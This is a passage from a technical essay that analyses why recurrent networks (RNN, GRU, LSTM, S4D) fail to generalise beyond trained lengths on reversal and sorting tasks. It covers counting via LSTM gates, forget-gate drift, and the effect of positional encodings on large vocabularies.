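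For the LSTM, the average score leaves other possibilities open, such as perfect reversal up to length 140 and guessing from there on. Results under different training conditions can at least show how stable the number is. Delétang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a format where each network reads its own previous output token in place of a blank, and He and Wu trained new LSTMs of the same size with blanks:

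| Network | Training | Mean score, lengths 41–500 | Equivalent number of tokens recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | Delétang and colleagues, blanks | 60.4% | 38 |
| LSTM | Delétang and colleagues, blanks | 59.5% | 35 |
| Simple RNN | Delétang and colleagues, own output | 62.4% | 45 |
| LSTM | Delétang and colleagues, own output | 58.1% | 30 |
| LSTM | He and Wu, blanks | 59.8% | 36 |

All five means correspond to between 30 and 45 tokens, near the longest trained length. The simple RNN's lead is within the variation between seeds when the networks read blanks, but it is clear when they read their own output, where the means are more than four points apart and the standard deviations are 0.1.

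Another task in the benchmark, writing a binary string twice in its original order, gives a rough check on the explanation from delays. As in copying, every delay grows with the length of the input, and no part of a long string resembles the training task. The simple RNN's best score is 50.3%, which is chance, as the explanation predicts. The LSTM still scores 57.6%, so it must retain some tokens in a way that does not depend on a fixed delay. The simple RNN's result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang's simple RNN could not learn copying even at the trained lengths.

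He and Wu trained their LSTMs on lengths 1 to 40, as Delétang and colleagues did, but for only 12,000 steps with 32 strings each, which makes 384,000 strings compared with Delétang and colleagues' 128 million. He and Wu counted a network as having fitted the task if it got at least 99% of tokens right on new strings of 31 to 40 tokens, and they gave each of three seeds up to three attempts. None of the LSTMs met this standard on reversal. Their 59.8% is therefore evidence that reversal is hard to learn with this much training, but it doesn't show how well a network that had mastered the shorter lengths would reverse longer strings.

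The same training was sufficient on other tasks. Across the benchmark, 19 of He and Wu's LSTM runs fitted their training lengths, and 12 of those scored at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. All 12 were on tasks that a network can solve with a fixed number of states, such as parity.

Delétang and colleagues state that training for a million steps gave nearly optimal training performance on all tasks and architectures. Yet their LSTMs average 59.5% at lengths 41 to 500, almost the same as He and Wu's. We can therefore infer little from a score of about 60% at those lengths about how well a network reverses strings of length 40.

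### Why access to every state is not enough

Attention made almost no difference to length generalisation in Merrill's experiment. Networks were trained on 800 strings of about 10 tokens and tested on strings of about 50. The best of ten trials scored 51.6% without attention and 51.7% with it. Attention stores an encoder state for every token, so it should have solved the problem if the only cause were forgetting the early tokens.

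These scores are low even compared with those in the other experiments. A network that recalled 10 tokens out of 50 and guessed the rest would score 60%, whereas a score of 51.7% corresponds to recalling fewer than two. LSTMs therefore do not always recall about one training string's worth of tokens. Merrill also cites an LSTM by Hao and colleagues (2018) that had ten hidden units, used the same distribution of strings, and scored 92.5% on short strings and 73.3% on long ones. The long-string score corresponds to recalling about 23 tokens, more than twice the typical training length. Two LSTMs with similar accuracy on short strings can therefore perform very differently on long ones.

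A network can learn a general rule from 800 strings. Hao and colleagues also tested a network with a stack, which reversed the long strings perfectly after training on that amount of data. Wang's networks with attention were trained on 10,000 strings and had much larger states, but they still got most answers at untrained lengths wrong.

The decoder uses attention to read a weighted mix of the stored encoder states. In Merrill's idealised analysis, where one position has the highest score, this mix is the encoder state at that position, so the other states remain in memory but have no effect on the next token. Attention lets the decoder look up a position, but the network has to learn the rule for choosing it during training. For reversal, the rule is to move back one position at each step.

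Nothing in the learned score used for this choice specifies "one position further back", so the states must carry some information about their position in the string. The tokens alone can't identify a position, especially in binary strings, where about half of the positions contain the same token. A network could solve the training strings with states that encode the step number and a decoder that looks up step 15, then 14, then 13. On a string of 20 letters, the decoder would have to look up step 20, a value that neither it nor the encoder was trained on.

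The errors of Wang's LSTMs are consistent with this kind of failure. Outside the trained lengths, attention raised the share of fully correct answers from 12.42% to 25.79% but reduced token accuracy from 61.99% to 41.95%. Wang also measured how much of each answer came before the first error. Among the wrong answers, this averaged about 47% without attention and 15% with it. The LSTM without attention typically goes wrong around the middle of the reversal, while the one with attention either gets the whole answer right or goes wrong after a few letters, as one would expect if it looks up the wrong positions.

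Copying with attention always begins at position 1, while reversal begins at the last position, which is new in every string longer than those in training. This may be why the GRU and the LSTM with attention did better on copying than on reversal at untrained lengths. The GRU scored 37.41% on copying and 23.54% on reversal, and the LSTM scored 36.37% and 25.79%. The simple RNN shows the opposite pattern, with 25.52% on copying and 40.14% on reversal, so the starting position cannot be the only factor.

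## How trained recurrent networks sort by counting

The simple RNN reversed strings better than the GRU and the LSTM but was by far the worst of the three at sorting. A network can sort tokens from a small vocabulary by counting how often each one occurs, and an LSTM's gates are well suited to counting. Delétang and colleagues' best LSTM, trained on strings of at most 40 tokens, sorted strings of up to 500 tokens with few errors. Wang's LSTM correctly sorted only about a third of the strings outside its trained lengths.

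### One counter for each kind of token

To sort by counting, a network keeps one counter for each kind of token and adds 1 to it whenever that token arrives. At each output step, it writes the lowest token whose counter is above zero and subtracts 1 from that counter. With a vocabulary of 0 to 3, the string 3, 1, 3, 0 works out like this:

| Step | Reads | Writes | Count of 0 | Count of 1 | Count of 2 | Count of 3 |
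|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | blank | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | blank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | blank | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | blank | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token 2 was not in the input, so the network skips it at step 7. The rule is the same at every length and depends only on whether a counter is zero.

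A network that reads blanks doesn't need a counter for the highest token, because that token fills the remaining steps, so sorting $K$ kinds of token takes $K-1$ counters. He and Wu tested whether fewer would be enough, using a machine in which a trained controller updates a fixed number of separate counters. With three, four and five kinds of token, none of 15 runs with fewer than $K-1$ counters learned to sort even at the trained lengths. With exactly $K-1$, one run in three sorted perfectly at every tested length. An LSTM with 256 cell entries has ample room for four counters, so the question is how accurately it can count.

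### How gates make a counter

Each entry of an LSTM's cell state follows the update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t$. Weiss and colleagues point out that four settings of the gates and the candidate turn an entry into a counter:

| Operation | Forget gate $f_t$ | Input gate $i_t$ | Candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Leave unchanged | 1 | 0 | any value |
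| Reset to zero | 0 | 0 | any value |

When a 3 arrives, the entry for 3 should increase by 1 and the others should stay the same. When a blank arrives, the input doesn't indicate which entry to change, so the gates have to determine this from the previous state $h_{t-1}$. That state contains the tanh of each counter, which is 0 for a count of 0, 0.76 for 1 and 0.96 for 2. The sorting rule only needs to distinguish zero from nonzero counts, and these values are far enough apart for that. Large counts have nearly equal tanh values, so comparing two large counters would be unreliable, as Weiss and colleagues note.

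Every gate value in the table is 0 or 1, the ends of the sigmoid's range. Large weights push a gate towards these values, where small changes in the weights have little effect on it, so Weiss and colleagues consider the settings relatively easy to reach and maintain.

The GRU has no such settings. Its update is

$$h_t = z_t h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\tilde{h}_t$$

where the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ between −1 and 1. The new state is an average of the old state and the candidate, so it can never leave the range from −1 to 1, however long the input. To keep the old value in full, the gate must be 1, and then nothing new gets in. This is why Merrill's analysis groups the GRU with the simple RNN, as a machine with a fixed number of states.

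A GRU can still count within limits. It could move an entry a tenth of the way towards 1 for each token, which gives $1 - 0.9^n$ after $n$ tokens. But the entry then changes by only 0.0015 between 40 and 41 tokens, and by less than 0.000003 between 100 and 101. The GRU also can't undo a step, so it would need a second entry to count down. And the gate has to stay at exactly the right intermediate value, where small errors in the weights matter. Similarly, a simple RNN can count in small steps inside the tanh function, but it soon runs out of range beyond the counts in its training data.

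### How a trained counter drifts

A sigmoid only approaches 1, so an LSTM's forget gate normally loses a little of the count at each step. At 0.999, an entry keeps 96% of its value after 40 steps but only 61% after 500:

$$0.999^{40} \approx 0.96 \qquad 0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

The loss matters a great deal for sorting. Suppose that a network has forget gates of 0.999 and is otherwise perfect, and that it reads 500 evenly mixed tokens, 100 of each of five kinds. It loses part of each count while reading and more while the counter waits its turn during writing:

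| Token | Correct number | Counter after reading | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 79 | 76 |
| 1 | 100 | 79 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 79 | 66 |
| 3 | 100 | 79 | 62 |
| 4 | 100 | not needed | 226 |

Only about 47% of the tokens end up in the right place, half as many as a program that counted only the string's length would get right. In a typical string of 40 tokens, however, the same gates lose less than half a token from each counter. A network that rounds to the nearest whole number would sort that string perfectly, so training at those lengths does little to improve the gates. The error signal reaching a gate is also proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, which is about 0.001 when the gate is at 0.999.

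Weiss and colleagues observed drift in trained networks. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. A network can solve this by counting up and then down, much as in sorting. After training with $n$ up to 100, the LSTM was reliable up to $n = 256$. Beyond that, it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one extra b.

Plots of the cell state showed that the LSTM was counting, but imprecisely. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a network that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the counter is at 1 instead of 0, so the network would predict another b. Their LSTM must have been more precise. If it began to fail when the count was off by half a token, its steps up and down differed by only about 0.002.

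On a harder version with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, the LSTM was trained up to $n = 50$ and was reliable up to $n = 100$. The GRU did much worse on both tasks. On the first, it accepted strings with one extra b from $n = 39$, well within its trained range. On the second, it accepted nine a's followed by ten b's and twelve c's. The LSTM classified 100% of random test strings correctly on the first task, with $n$ up to about 200, and 98.6% on the second, with $n$ up to about 150, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU.

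Researchers have also tested LSTM counters on bracket sequences, where the network must track how many brackets are open. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained on sequences of 2 to 50 brackets, tested on 52 to 100, and concluded that LSTMs can learn this kind of counting. But the test sequences were at most twice as long as the longest training sequence, and even a long sequence can have few brackets open at once. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM also worked at twice its trained range. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) surveys earlier work and reports that recurrent networks always lose some accuracy when counting beyond the scale of their training data.

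Even if an architecture can count exactly, training may not find the right weights. Weiss and colleagues show that a simple RNN can count without limit if ReLU replaces its tanh. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. One entry counts up, another counts down, and the network compares them. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), however, many single-cell ReLU networks did not learn to recognise bracket sequences at all, even though the task needs only one counter, so the experimenters trained 30 and kept the ten best.

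### Sorting five kinds of token

Delétang and colleagues' results are consistent with the differences between the gates. On strings of 41 to 500 tokens, their best LSTM placed 99.3% of tokens correctly and their best simple RNN 27.9%, compared with 20% for random guessing. A program that counted only the length would score about 90%, well below the LSTM, so the LSTM must have kept track of the individual kinds of token. They examined the internal workings of several other networks but not this LSTM's cell state, so the evidence that it used counters is indirect.

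The best run is not typical of the LSTM, which averaged 79.4% over seeds with a standard deviation of 21.9 points. Since no run scored above 99.3%, a spread that large means at least one scored below 60%. The simple RNN's runs varied less and averaged 22.5%, barely better than guessing.

He and Wu's LSTMs appear at first to contradict the 99.3%. All three met He and Wu's 99% standard near the top of the trained lengths, where counting only the length would give about 76%, so they too had learned to track the kinds. Yet none of them met the same standard at lengths 41 to 500, which is why sorting is missing from the tasks on which their LSTMs extrapolated. (He and Wu also list a score of 99.3% for the LSTM, but it is the published result of Delétang and colleagues.)

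However, the three runs averaged 90.6%, which is higher than the average that Delétang and colleagues reported and just above their 90% threshold for success. The apparent contradiction comes mostly from comparing a best run with an average, and a 90% threshold with a 99% one.

Small differences in the gates could account for the rest. If leaking forget gates are the only source of error and the tokens are evenly mixed, a network with gates that stay within 0.00002 of 1 would average about 99.3% over lengths 41 to 500, and one with gates 0.0002 away would average about 90.6%. Both networks would sort typical strings of 40 tokens without error, so no test at the trained lengths would distinguish them. Longer training might bring the gates closer to 1, but nobody has measured the gates in either set of LSTMs.

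The ability to count can also hinder length generalisation. In seven runs, He and Wu's LSTMs fitted their training lengths but failed to extrapolate. Three of these runs were on sorting, one on arithmetic with brackets, and three on following a series of moves around a cycle of five positions. The cycle task needs only five states, but the LSTMs averaged 50.2% on longer inputs. An LSTM could have solved the short inputs by counting net moves and working out the position from the total, a method that would drift as inputs grew longer. Delétang and colleagues found LSTMs with an added stack less consistent than simple RNNs with a stack. They suggest that, because an LSTM can count, it does not always settle into a fixed set of states when the task calls for one.

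### Sorting 26 letters

Wang trained encoder-decoders to sort strings of letters into ascending or descending order. The table gives full-sequence accuracy, again from the best of three runs and with the same trained and untrained lengths as for reversal:

| Network | Ascending, trained lengths | Ascending, other lengths | Descending, trained lengths | Descending, other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
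| Simple RNN | 6.48% | 0.02% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| GRU | 99.50% | 42.72% | 99.19% | 34.33% |
| LSTM | 99.74% | 35.66% | 99.66% | 37.08% |
| Simple RNN with attention | 99.03% | 10.89% | 99.05% | 14.65% |
| GRU with attention | 99.69% | 31.06% | 99.78% | 31.12% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.73% | 31.43% | 99.69% | 32.35% |

The simple RNN without attention could not fit its training data. It correctly sorted 37.28% of its training strings into ascending order and 24.01% into descending order, so its failure at other lengths is not specific evidence about length generalisation.

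Without attention, the GRU and the LSTM sorted new strings of the trained lengths much more accurately than they reversed them. Wang attributes this to the encoder counting each letter and the decoder retrieving the letters from the counts. The effect of attention fits this account, since a network that carries the counts in its state has little need to look up individual letters. Attention improved both networks' reversal at lengths they weren't trained on, but it lowered all four of their sorting scores.

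The GRU did as well as the LSTM, although the GRU's state cannot hold an unbounded count. At untrained lengths, it scored seven points higher than the LSTM when sorting in ascending order and three points lower in descending order. These figures come from only the best of three runs, so neither network has a clear lead.

This result is consistent with the theory, because Wang's strings mostly require the GRU to store only small counts. A string of 30 letters contains each letter 1.15 times on average, and in about 98% of such strings no letter occurs more than five times. A GRU with 512 units can easily store counts from 0 to 5. The difference between the gates should appear when there are few kinds of token and hundreds of each, as in the benchmark of Delétang and colleagues. But they did not test a GRU, and He and Wu used one only as the controller of their machine.

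Drift also does not explain why both networks fail at other lengths. Reading and writing 30 letters takes about 60 steps, and a forget gate of 0.999 would reduce a count by less than 6% over that many steps. With counts this small, rounding would correct most of the loss.

Training may never have required a general counter. In about 95% of 15-letter strings, no letter occurs more than three times, so a network could learn "one b", "two b's" and "three b's" as separate patterns without learning that each further b adds the same amount. Longer strings also contain more different letters. The average is about 12 for a string of 15 and about 18 for a string of 30, and no training string could contain 18. Wang gives only overall scores for sorting, so we don't know which lengths caused the errors. The LSTM sorted between 14% and 48% of the strings with 16 to 30 letters into ascending order, depending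 on how many short strings it got right.

### Why 99.3% and 36% can both be right

The two LSTM scores measure different things. When a sorting network miscounts one token, everything after it shifts by one place, and token accuracy falls further the more boundaries between different tokens come later. With five kinds of token and a length of 500, missing one 0 makes four positions wrong, and token accuracy is still 99.2%. With 26 letters and a length of 30, missing one "a" typically makes more than half of the positions wrong. Full-sequence accuracy counts both answers as wrong.

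The score of 99.3% is therefore compatible with many incorrect answers. If every answer at lengths 41 to 500 had exactly one wrong token, the average token accuracy would be 99.5%. Token accuracy alone cannot show whether the LSTM of Delétang and colleagues sorted most strings without a mistake or almost none.

Several other differences separate the two experiments, and only some of them have been tested on LSTMs that sort:

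| Difference | Delétang and colleagues | Wang | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 5 | 26 | no |
| Trained lengths | 1–40 | 6–15 | no |
| Training data | 128 million fresh strings | 10,000 strings, reused | partly |
| Measure | token accuracy | full-sequence accuracy | no, neither paper gives both |
| Runs | best over ten seeds and three learning rates | best of three | partly, through averages |
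| Output format | blanks | own output, with end symbol | partly |

Delétang and colleagues report that an LSTM reading its own output instead of blanks scores 92.9% in its best run and 93.0% on average. The best run can't score below the average, so at least one number is wrong, and the apparent drop in the best score from 99.3% may not be real. The average is higher than the 79.4% with blanks, which suggests that reading its own output makes an LSTM more consistent at sorting. This is plausible because the last token written identifies the counter to reduce. The experiment ended the output automatically at the correct length, so it did not test whether the network could write the end symbol at the right point. Wang's decoder had to stop by itself, and one miscounted letter was enough to make it stop too early or too late.

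He and Wu's LSTMs averaged 90.6% after training on 384,000 fresh strings, so sorting five kinds of token does not require anywhere near 128 million. But 384,000 is still far more than 10,000, and no experiment has trained an LSTM on a small, fixed set of strings with five kinds of token.

Vocabulary size and the trained lengths may matter most, because together they determine how high a network has to count in training. A 40-token string from a vocabulary of five contains each token eight times on average, while a 15-letter string from a 26-letter alphabet contains each letter less than once. Training one LSTM on five letters at lengths 6 to 15 and another on 26 letters at lengths 1 to 40 would help separate the two factors, particularly if the experimenters reported both token accuracy and full-sequence accuracy at each length.

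## What a position signal adds within the trained lengths

A large vocabulary makes both reversal and sorting harder, even when every training and test sequence has the same length. Morita found that joining each token to a vector that encodes its step number unexpectedly reduces this difficulty. Researchers developed such positional encodings for Transformers, which take in all tokens at once and would otherwise have no record of their order. A recurrent network should not need them, because it reads one token at a time, and reading 8 and then 29 generally leaves it in a different state from reading 29 and then 8.

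### The encoding and the main result

Morita took the encoding from the original Transformer. The vector for step $t$ has $D = 512$ entries, arranged in 256 pairs, and pair $i$ contains the sine and cosine of one angle:

$$PE_{t,i} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big(\sin \omega_i(t-1),\ \cos \omega_i(t-1)\big), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/D}$$

Each pair turns like a clock hand, by the angle $\omega_i$ at every step. The fastest hand completes a turn in about 6.3 steps and the slowest in about 60,000, so together they distinguish both neighbouring and distant steps. The factor in front gives every vector a length of 1.

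The step numbering continues while the network writes. With 64 input tokens, the commands to write have step numbers 65 to 128, and nothing in the encoding links the step at which a token arrives to the step at which the network must write it. Morita chose reversal partly because copying might be too easy with such a clock. In copying at one fixed length, all tokens have the same delay, so each clock hand turns by the same angle for every token, and a network could match the rotated step labels. In reversal the delays differ, so no single rotation works for all tokens.

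The experiment compared a GRU, an LSTM and S4D, each with one layer and 512 hidden units. S4D is a state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent layer whose update is linear in the previous state:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ don't change with the time step or the token, and $A$ is diagonal. Morita trained each network for 300,000 steps to reverse 64 random integers, with and without positional encoding.

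Accuracy fell as the vocabulary grew when the networks had no position encoding. With the encoding, the LSTM got more than 95% of tokens right for every vocabulary from 256 to 16,384 integers, and the GRU did so for vocabularies from 32 to 256. The encoding also improved S4D's performance on large vocabularies. Neither longer training nor larger batches improved the networks without the encoding.

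A network with 95% token accuracy is still unreliable at reversal, because it makes about three errors in every 64 tokens. If errors were independent, fewer than 4% of its 64-token answers would be fully correct. Morita does not report full-sequence accuracy, but does report the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring tokens needed to correct each answer. The encoding reduced that number too.

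### Larger vocabularies but not longer sequences

An earlier version of Morita's paper contains several tests omitted from the final version, some of which help clarify what the encoding does. One test used a vocabulary of only two tokens and increased the sequence length from 64 to 512, training the networks separately at each length. The LSTM's accuracy fell as length increased, with or without the encoding, and the GRU and the simple RNN did worse with the encoding.

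Longer sequences and larger vocabularies both require more memory, so Morita also increased one while reducing the other to keep the number of possible inputs constant. The LSTM reversed 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 8, and so on. Each combination requires 768 bits. The encoding helped more when the vocabulary was large than when the sequence was long, so its benefit depends on something other than how much information the network has to store.

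To test whether a network could also learn new tokens without changing how it reverses, Morita froze all the weights of trained LSTMs and doubled the vocabulary, training only the embeddings and output weights added for the new tokens. This worked better in the LSTM with the encoding, even at vocabulary sizes of 128 to 512, where the two networks had been almost equal when they learned all the tokens from scratch. The recurrent weights of the LSTM with the encoding therefore depended less on the particular tokens in its original training. This is a kind of generalisation, but to new tokens rather than new lengths.

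The benefit disappeared when Morita replaced the integers with random vectors of 8 to 512 numbers and scored the networks on how closely they reproduced each vector. The GRU and the LSTM did about equally well with and without the encoding, and the simple RNN did worse with it when the vectors had 64 or more dimensions. This vocabulary is in one sense infinite, since practically no input occurs twice, but one shared set of input weights handles all the vectors. Each integer, by contrast, has its own embedding, which the network must learn from that integer's occurrences. This suggests that the trouble with large vocabularies has to do with learning about each token separately.

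### Rare tokens disturb the recall of other tokens

As the vocabulary grows, each token becomes rarer. Morita trained on batches of 512 sequences, or 32,768 tokens. An average batch contains each integer 128 times when the vocabulary has 256 integers, and twice when it has 16,384.

To study the effect of rarity directly, Morita divided the vocabulary into a frequent half and a rare half. Morita states that frequent tokens were three times as likely as rare ones, but the probabilities in the paper make them seven times as likely. The networks trained on random mixtures of both. Each test sequence contained one target token, whose recall Morita measured, and 63 other tokens ("disturbants") that were either all frequent or all rare. The target could be frequent or rare and appear at any of the 64 positions.

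One might expect networks to forget the rare tokens themselves. In fact they recalled rare targets well as long as the disturbants were frequent. The damage came from rare disturbants, and frequent targets suffered from it too:

| Network | Vocabulary | With rare disturbants, no encoding | With rare disturbants and encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 64 | poor recall even of frequent targets | nearly perfect, except for rare targets in the first half |
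| LSTM | 1,024 | worse recall, mainly of targets at steps 1–16 | nearly perfect |
| S4D | 2,048 | worse recall, mainly of targets at steps 17–32 | more robust |

The LSTM's weakness on the earliest tokens is easy to understand, because reversal requires it to retain a token from the first 16 steps for between 97 and 127 steps, while at least 48 other input tokens arrive. S4D recalled the earliest tokens well and was least accurate on those in the second quarter.

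Morita suggests that rare tokens act as noise that the network cannot filter out. In reversal, every token is the correct output at one step and irrelevant at the other 63. The network gets little training on a rare token, so its errors on that token stay large and change the weights a lot each time the token occurs. A Transformer is less affected because it can give irrelevant tokens low attention weights.

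However, some of the damage in this test may come from the unfamiliar combination of rare tokens and not from the rarity of each one. With the probabilities in the paper, an average training sequence contains eight rare tokens. It would contain sixteen if frequent tokens were only three times as likely as rare ones. A test sequence with 63 or 64 rare tokens is therefore unlike anything in training. The main experiment avoids this problem because its training and test sequences come from the same distribution, but the effect of rarity is harder to isolate there.

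### Measuring the stability of the gradient

Morita then looked for the cause in the training signal. When a network reverses 64 tokens, the token it must output at step 128 is the one it read at step 1, whatever the tokens in between. Suppose two sequences, $A$ and $B$, share their first token and differ in the other 63. For each sequence, those 63 tokens determine a function $f$ from the state after step 1 to the state at step 128. The gradient $\nabla f_i$ describes how entry $i$ of the final state responds to small changes in the state after step 1. For the LSTM, that earlier state includes the cell as well as $h_1$.

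Morita's measure of stability compares the gradients of the two sequences:

$$\text{stability}(A,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i^{A}\,\alpha_i^{B}\,\big(\nabla f_i^{A} \cdot \nabla f_i^{B}\big), \qquad \alpha_i^{s} = \frac{\|\nabla f_i^{s}\|}{\sum_{k} \|\nabla f_k^{s}\|}$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in the final state, and the weights $\alpha$ give more influence to the entries that respond most strongly. The dot product is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way, in which case the weight changes from the two sequences reinforce each other and the network can learn to carry the first token to the end. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions and the weight changes partly cancel.

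Morita computed this measure for 1,024 pairs of sequences at every 5,000th training step. Stability declined gradually in the GRU and rapidly in the LSTM when the disturbants were rare. With the encoding, stability stayed high in both networks, however frequent the target and the disturbants were.

These results fit the accuracy scores, but low stability could be a symptom of poor recall as well as a cause of it. If a network fails to protect the first token, its final state and its gradients will both depend on the disturbants. The scale of the stability score is also a problem. Morita treats 1 as the score for perfectly aligned gradients, but in the printed formula, doubling all the gradients quadruples the score. If the experiments used that formula, a falling score could reflect smaller gradients as well as less aligned ones.

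S4D does not fit the explanation. It recalled the first token more than 96% of the time under all conditions, so Morita moved the target to step 23, where S4D without the encoding was least accurate when the disturbants were rare. Its gradients were highly stable even there, and after 10,000 training steps they differed little between rare and frequent disturbants. Yet rare disturbants still reduced its accuracy, and the encoding helped.

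The S4D equation suggests why its gradients are so stable. The state after $k$ more steps depends on the current state through the matrix $A^k$, which is the same whichever tokens arrive. Disturbants can affect the gradient only in the layers that turn the state into an output. In a GRU or an LSTM, each token changes the gates and so changes how the old state carries over. High stability is therefore largely built into S4D, and it is weak evidence about whether the stored tokens interfere with each other. Some other mechanism must cause S4D's errors, and Morita does not identify it.

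### Ruling out simpler explanations

A network with the encoding has twice as many inputs and therefore more weights. To check whether the extra weights alone would help, Morita gave an LSTM two identical copies of each token's embedding, which made it as large as the network with the encoding. With a vocabulary of 16,384, this did not improve reversal or sorting.

The position signal does not have to be sinusoidal either. Morita replaced the sinusoidal vectors with fixed random vectors, one for each step, and in another test with vectors learned during training. Both improved the LSTM's accuracy, though less than the sinusoidal encoding did. Random vectors for steps 5 and 6 are no more alike than those for steps 5 and 60, so a network can benefit from distinct step labels even when they do not show which steps are close together.

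When Morita varied the sequence length between 32 and 64, the positional encoding still improved the LSTM's accuracy, so a fixed schedule for reading and writing does not explain the benefit. The sinusoidal encoding also led the random and learned ones by more than it did at the fixed length.

The network's own output could in principle provide some of the same information as the encoding, by showing which stored tokens are no longer needed. In the earlier version of the paper, Morita fed each output token back into an LSTM without the encoding. Accuracy improved when the LSTM received the correct previous token. When it received its own answers instead, accuracy remained low with large vocabularies, because one error led to others. Wrong answers do not affect the step number that the encoding supplies.

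### Sorting and other tasks

The position encoding helped the GRU and the LSTM handle large vocabularies slightly better when sorting 64 integers, even though input order does not affect the sorted output. The gain was much smaller than in reversal, and accuracy fell once the vocabulary exceeded 512 integers, with or without the encoding. The simple RNN improved by about two percentage points with a vocabulary of 64.

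Morita also examined the sorting networks' errors. Over 99.9% of the outputs were in ascending order, even those of the simple RNN. The networks had learned to order integers, but they output the wrong ones. With 512 units and up to 16,384 integers, an LSTM cannot keep a separate counter for each integer as it can with five kinds of token. It has to store the input in overlapping patterns, where tokens can interfere with one another.

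The small gain in sorting is therefore some evidence that the encoding does more than record the order of the input. It isn't conclusive, because at a fixed length of 64 the step number also shows how much of the answer the network has written. The network should output the lowest integer at step 65 and the highest at step 128.

Morita tested the LSTM on two further synthetic tasks, both with 16 input tokens. In the first, the network had to reverse the sequence while reading 16 new integers and adding each to the corresponding output token, wrapping around to the start of the vocabulary when a sum exceeded it. The encoding helped as the vocabulary grew from 896 to 1,088. The GRU could not learn this task. In the second, the network read 16 different integers, then saw one of them again and had to name the integer that came before it, which requires remembering both the tokens and their order.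 The encoding again helped the network handle larger vocabularies.

The position encoding did not help with ordinary text. Morita trained single-layer LSTMs to predict the next token in Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 32,768. He measured perplexity, which is lower when the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. The average over five runs was 37.8 without the encoding and 38.5 with it. The encoding made learning slightly faster at first, but the difference soon disappeared.

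This result limits how far the findings extend, because natural text is full of rare tokens. One possible reason for the difference is that the next word usually depends more on recent words than on distant ones, so an LSTM can predict reasonably well without remembering each early token, as reversal requires. Other language tasks may be closer to reversal. Morita cites Karanikolos and Refanidis (2019), who found that positional encoding improved an LSTM that summarises texts.

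### Keeping order, keeping time and resisting interference

The claim that recurrent networks struggle with position can mean three different things, and Morita's results bear on each of them differently.

Recurrent networks track order by design, since the same tokens in a different order lead to a different state. They can also provide the order signal for other systems. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) tested two ways of marking the order of stored passages in a language model with an added memory. As the text grew longer, accuracy declined much more slowly when a GRU read the passages in sequence than when the model used sinusoidal encodings.

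Keeping track of how many steps have passed is harder because the network needs a counter or some internal rhythm, and counters drift. A step label provides the count without error. If the lack of a clock had been the main obstacle in Morita's experiments, the label should also have helped with long binary strings, which have the longest delays, but it did not.

The earlier version of Morita's paper also includes a standard test of how long a network can hold information. An LSTM read 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 8, waited for 60 to 100 steps, and then had to repeat them in the same order. The encoding made no difference. Each run either reached perfect accuracy or stayed at chance.

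Resisting interference means keeping one token intact while others arrive, and this is where the encoding seems to help most. In an LSTM or a GRU, it is the job of the gates to protect stored tokens, but the network has to learn suitable gate settings first. Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, examined how this happens. For a GRU with update gate $z_t$ and candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$, the training signal for the gate is

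$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)$$

where $L$ is the error at the end of the sequence. The term $\partial L / \partial h_t$ has to travel back through all the later steps, so it is tiny for an early token unless the gates already preserve the state. The gates must therefore learn to protect early tokens from a signal that fades for lack of that protection.

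Fan tested this with sequences in which only the first and last tokens mattered. Each was 0 or 1, the network had to decide whether they differed, and all the tokens in between were irrelevant. GRUs and LSTMs with 10 hidden units managed longer sequences than simple RNNs did, but they too fell to chance as the length increased. Fan then changed 40% of the training sequences so that both relevant tokens stood near the end. The GRUs and LSTMs now solved much longer versions of the original task, while simple RNNs still failed, even with 24 units. In one successful GRU, the gates had come to preserve the state when an irrelevant token arrived and to update it when a relevant one did. (Fan trained separate networks for each length, so these results do not concern length generalisation.)

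Reversal always includes such easy cases, because the network must output the last input tokens almost immediately. Morita's test with a waiting period has none, because the network must retain every token for at least 69 steps. This may be why the LSTM learned either the whole task or none of it.

In another experiment, Fan used two pairs of relevant tokens and gave the network short examples for only one pair. Accuracy on the other pair also improved, but less than when both pairs had short examples. Fan's explanation is that the network can reuse what it has learned about preserving its state across irrelevant tokens, but must learn separately which tokens to store. If so, rare tokens would be especially hard for gates, because the network has few chances to learn how to respond to each one. The network cannot ignore rare tokens in reversal, because it has to store every token without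 damaging the others.

None of this explains why a step label makes the gradients more stable, and Morita has no mathematical account of it. One possible reason is that the label gives the gates an input that is the same at a given step in every sequence, so they depend less on poorly learned embeddings.

### Position signals in newer recurrent networks

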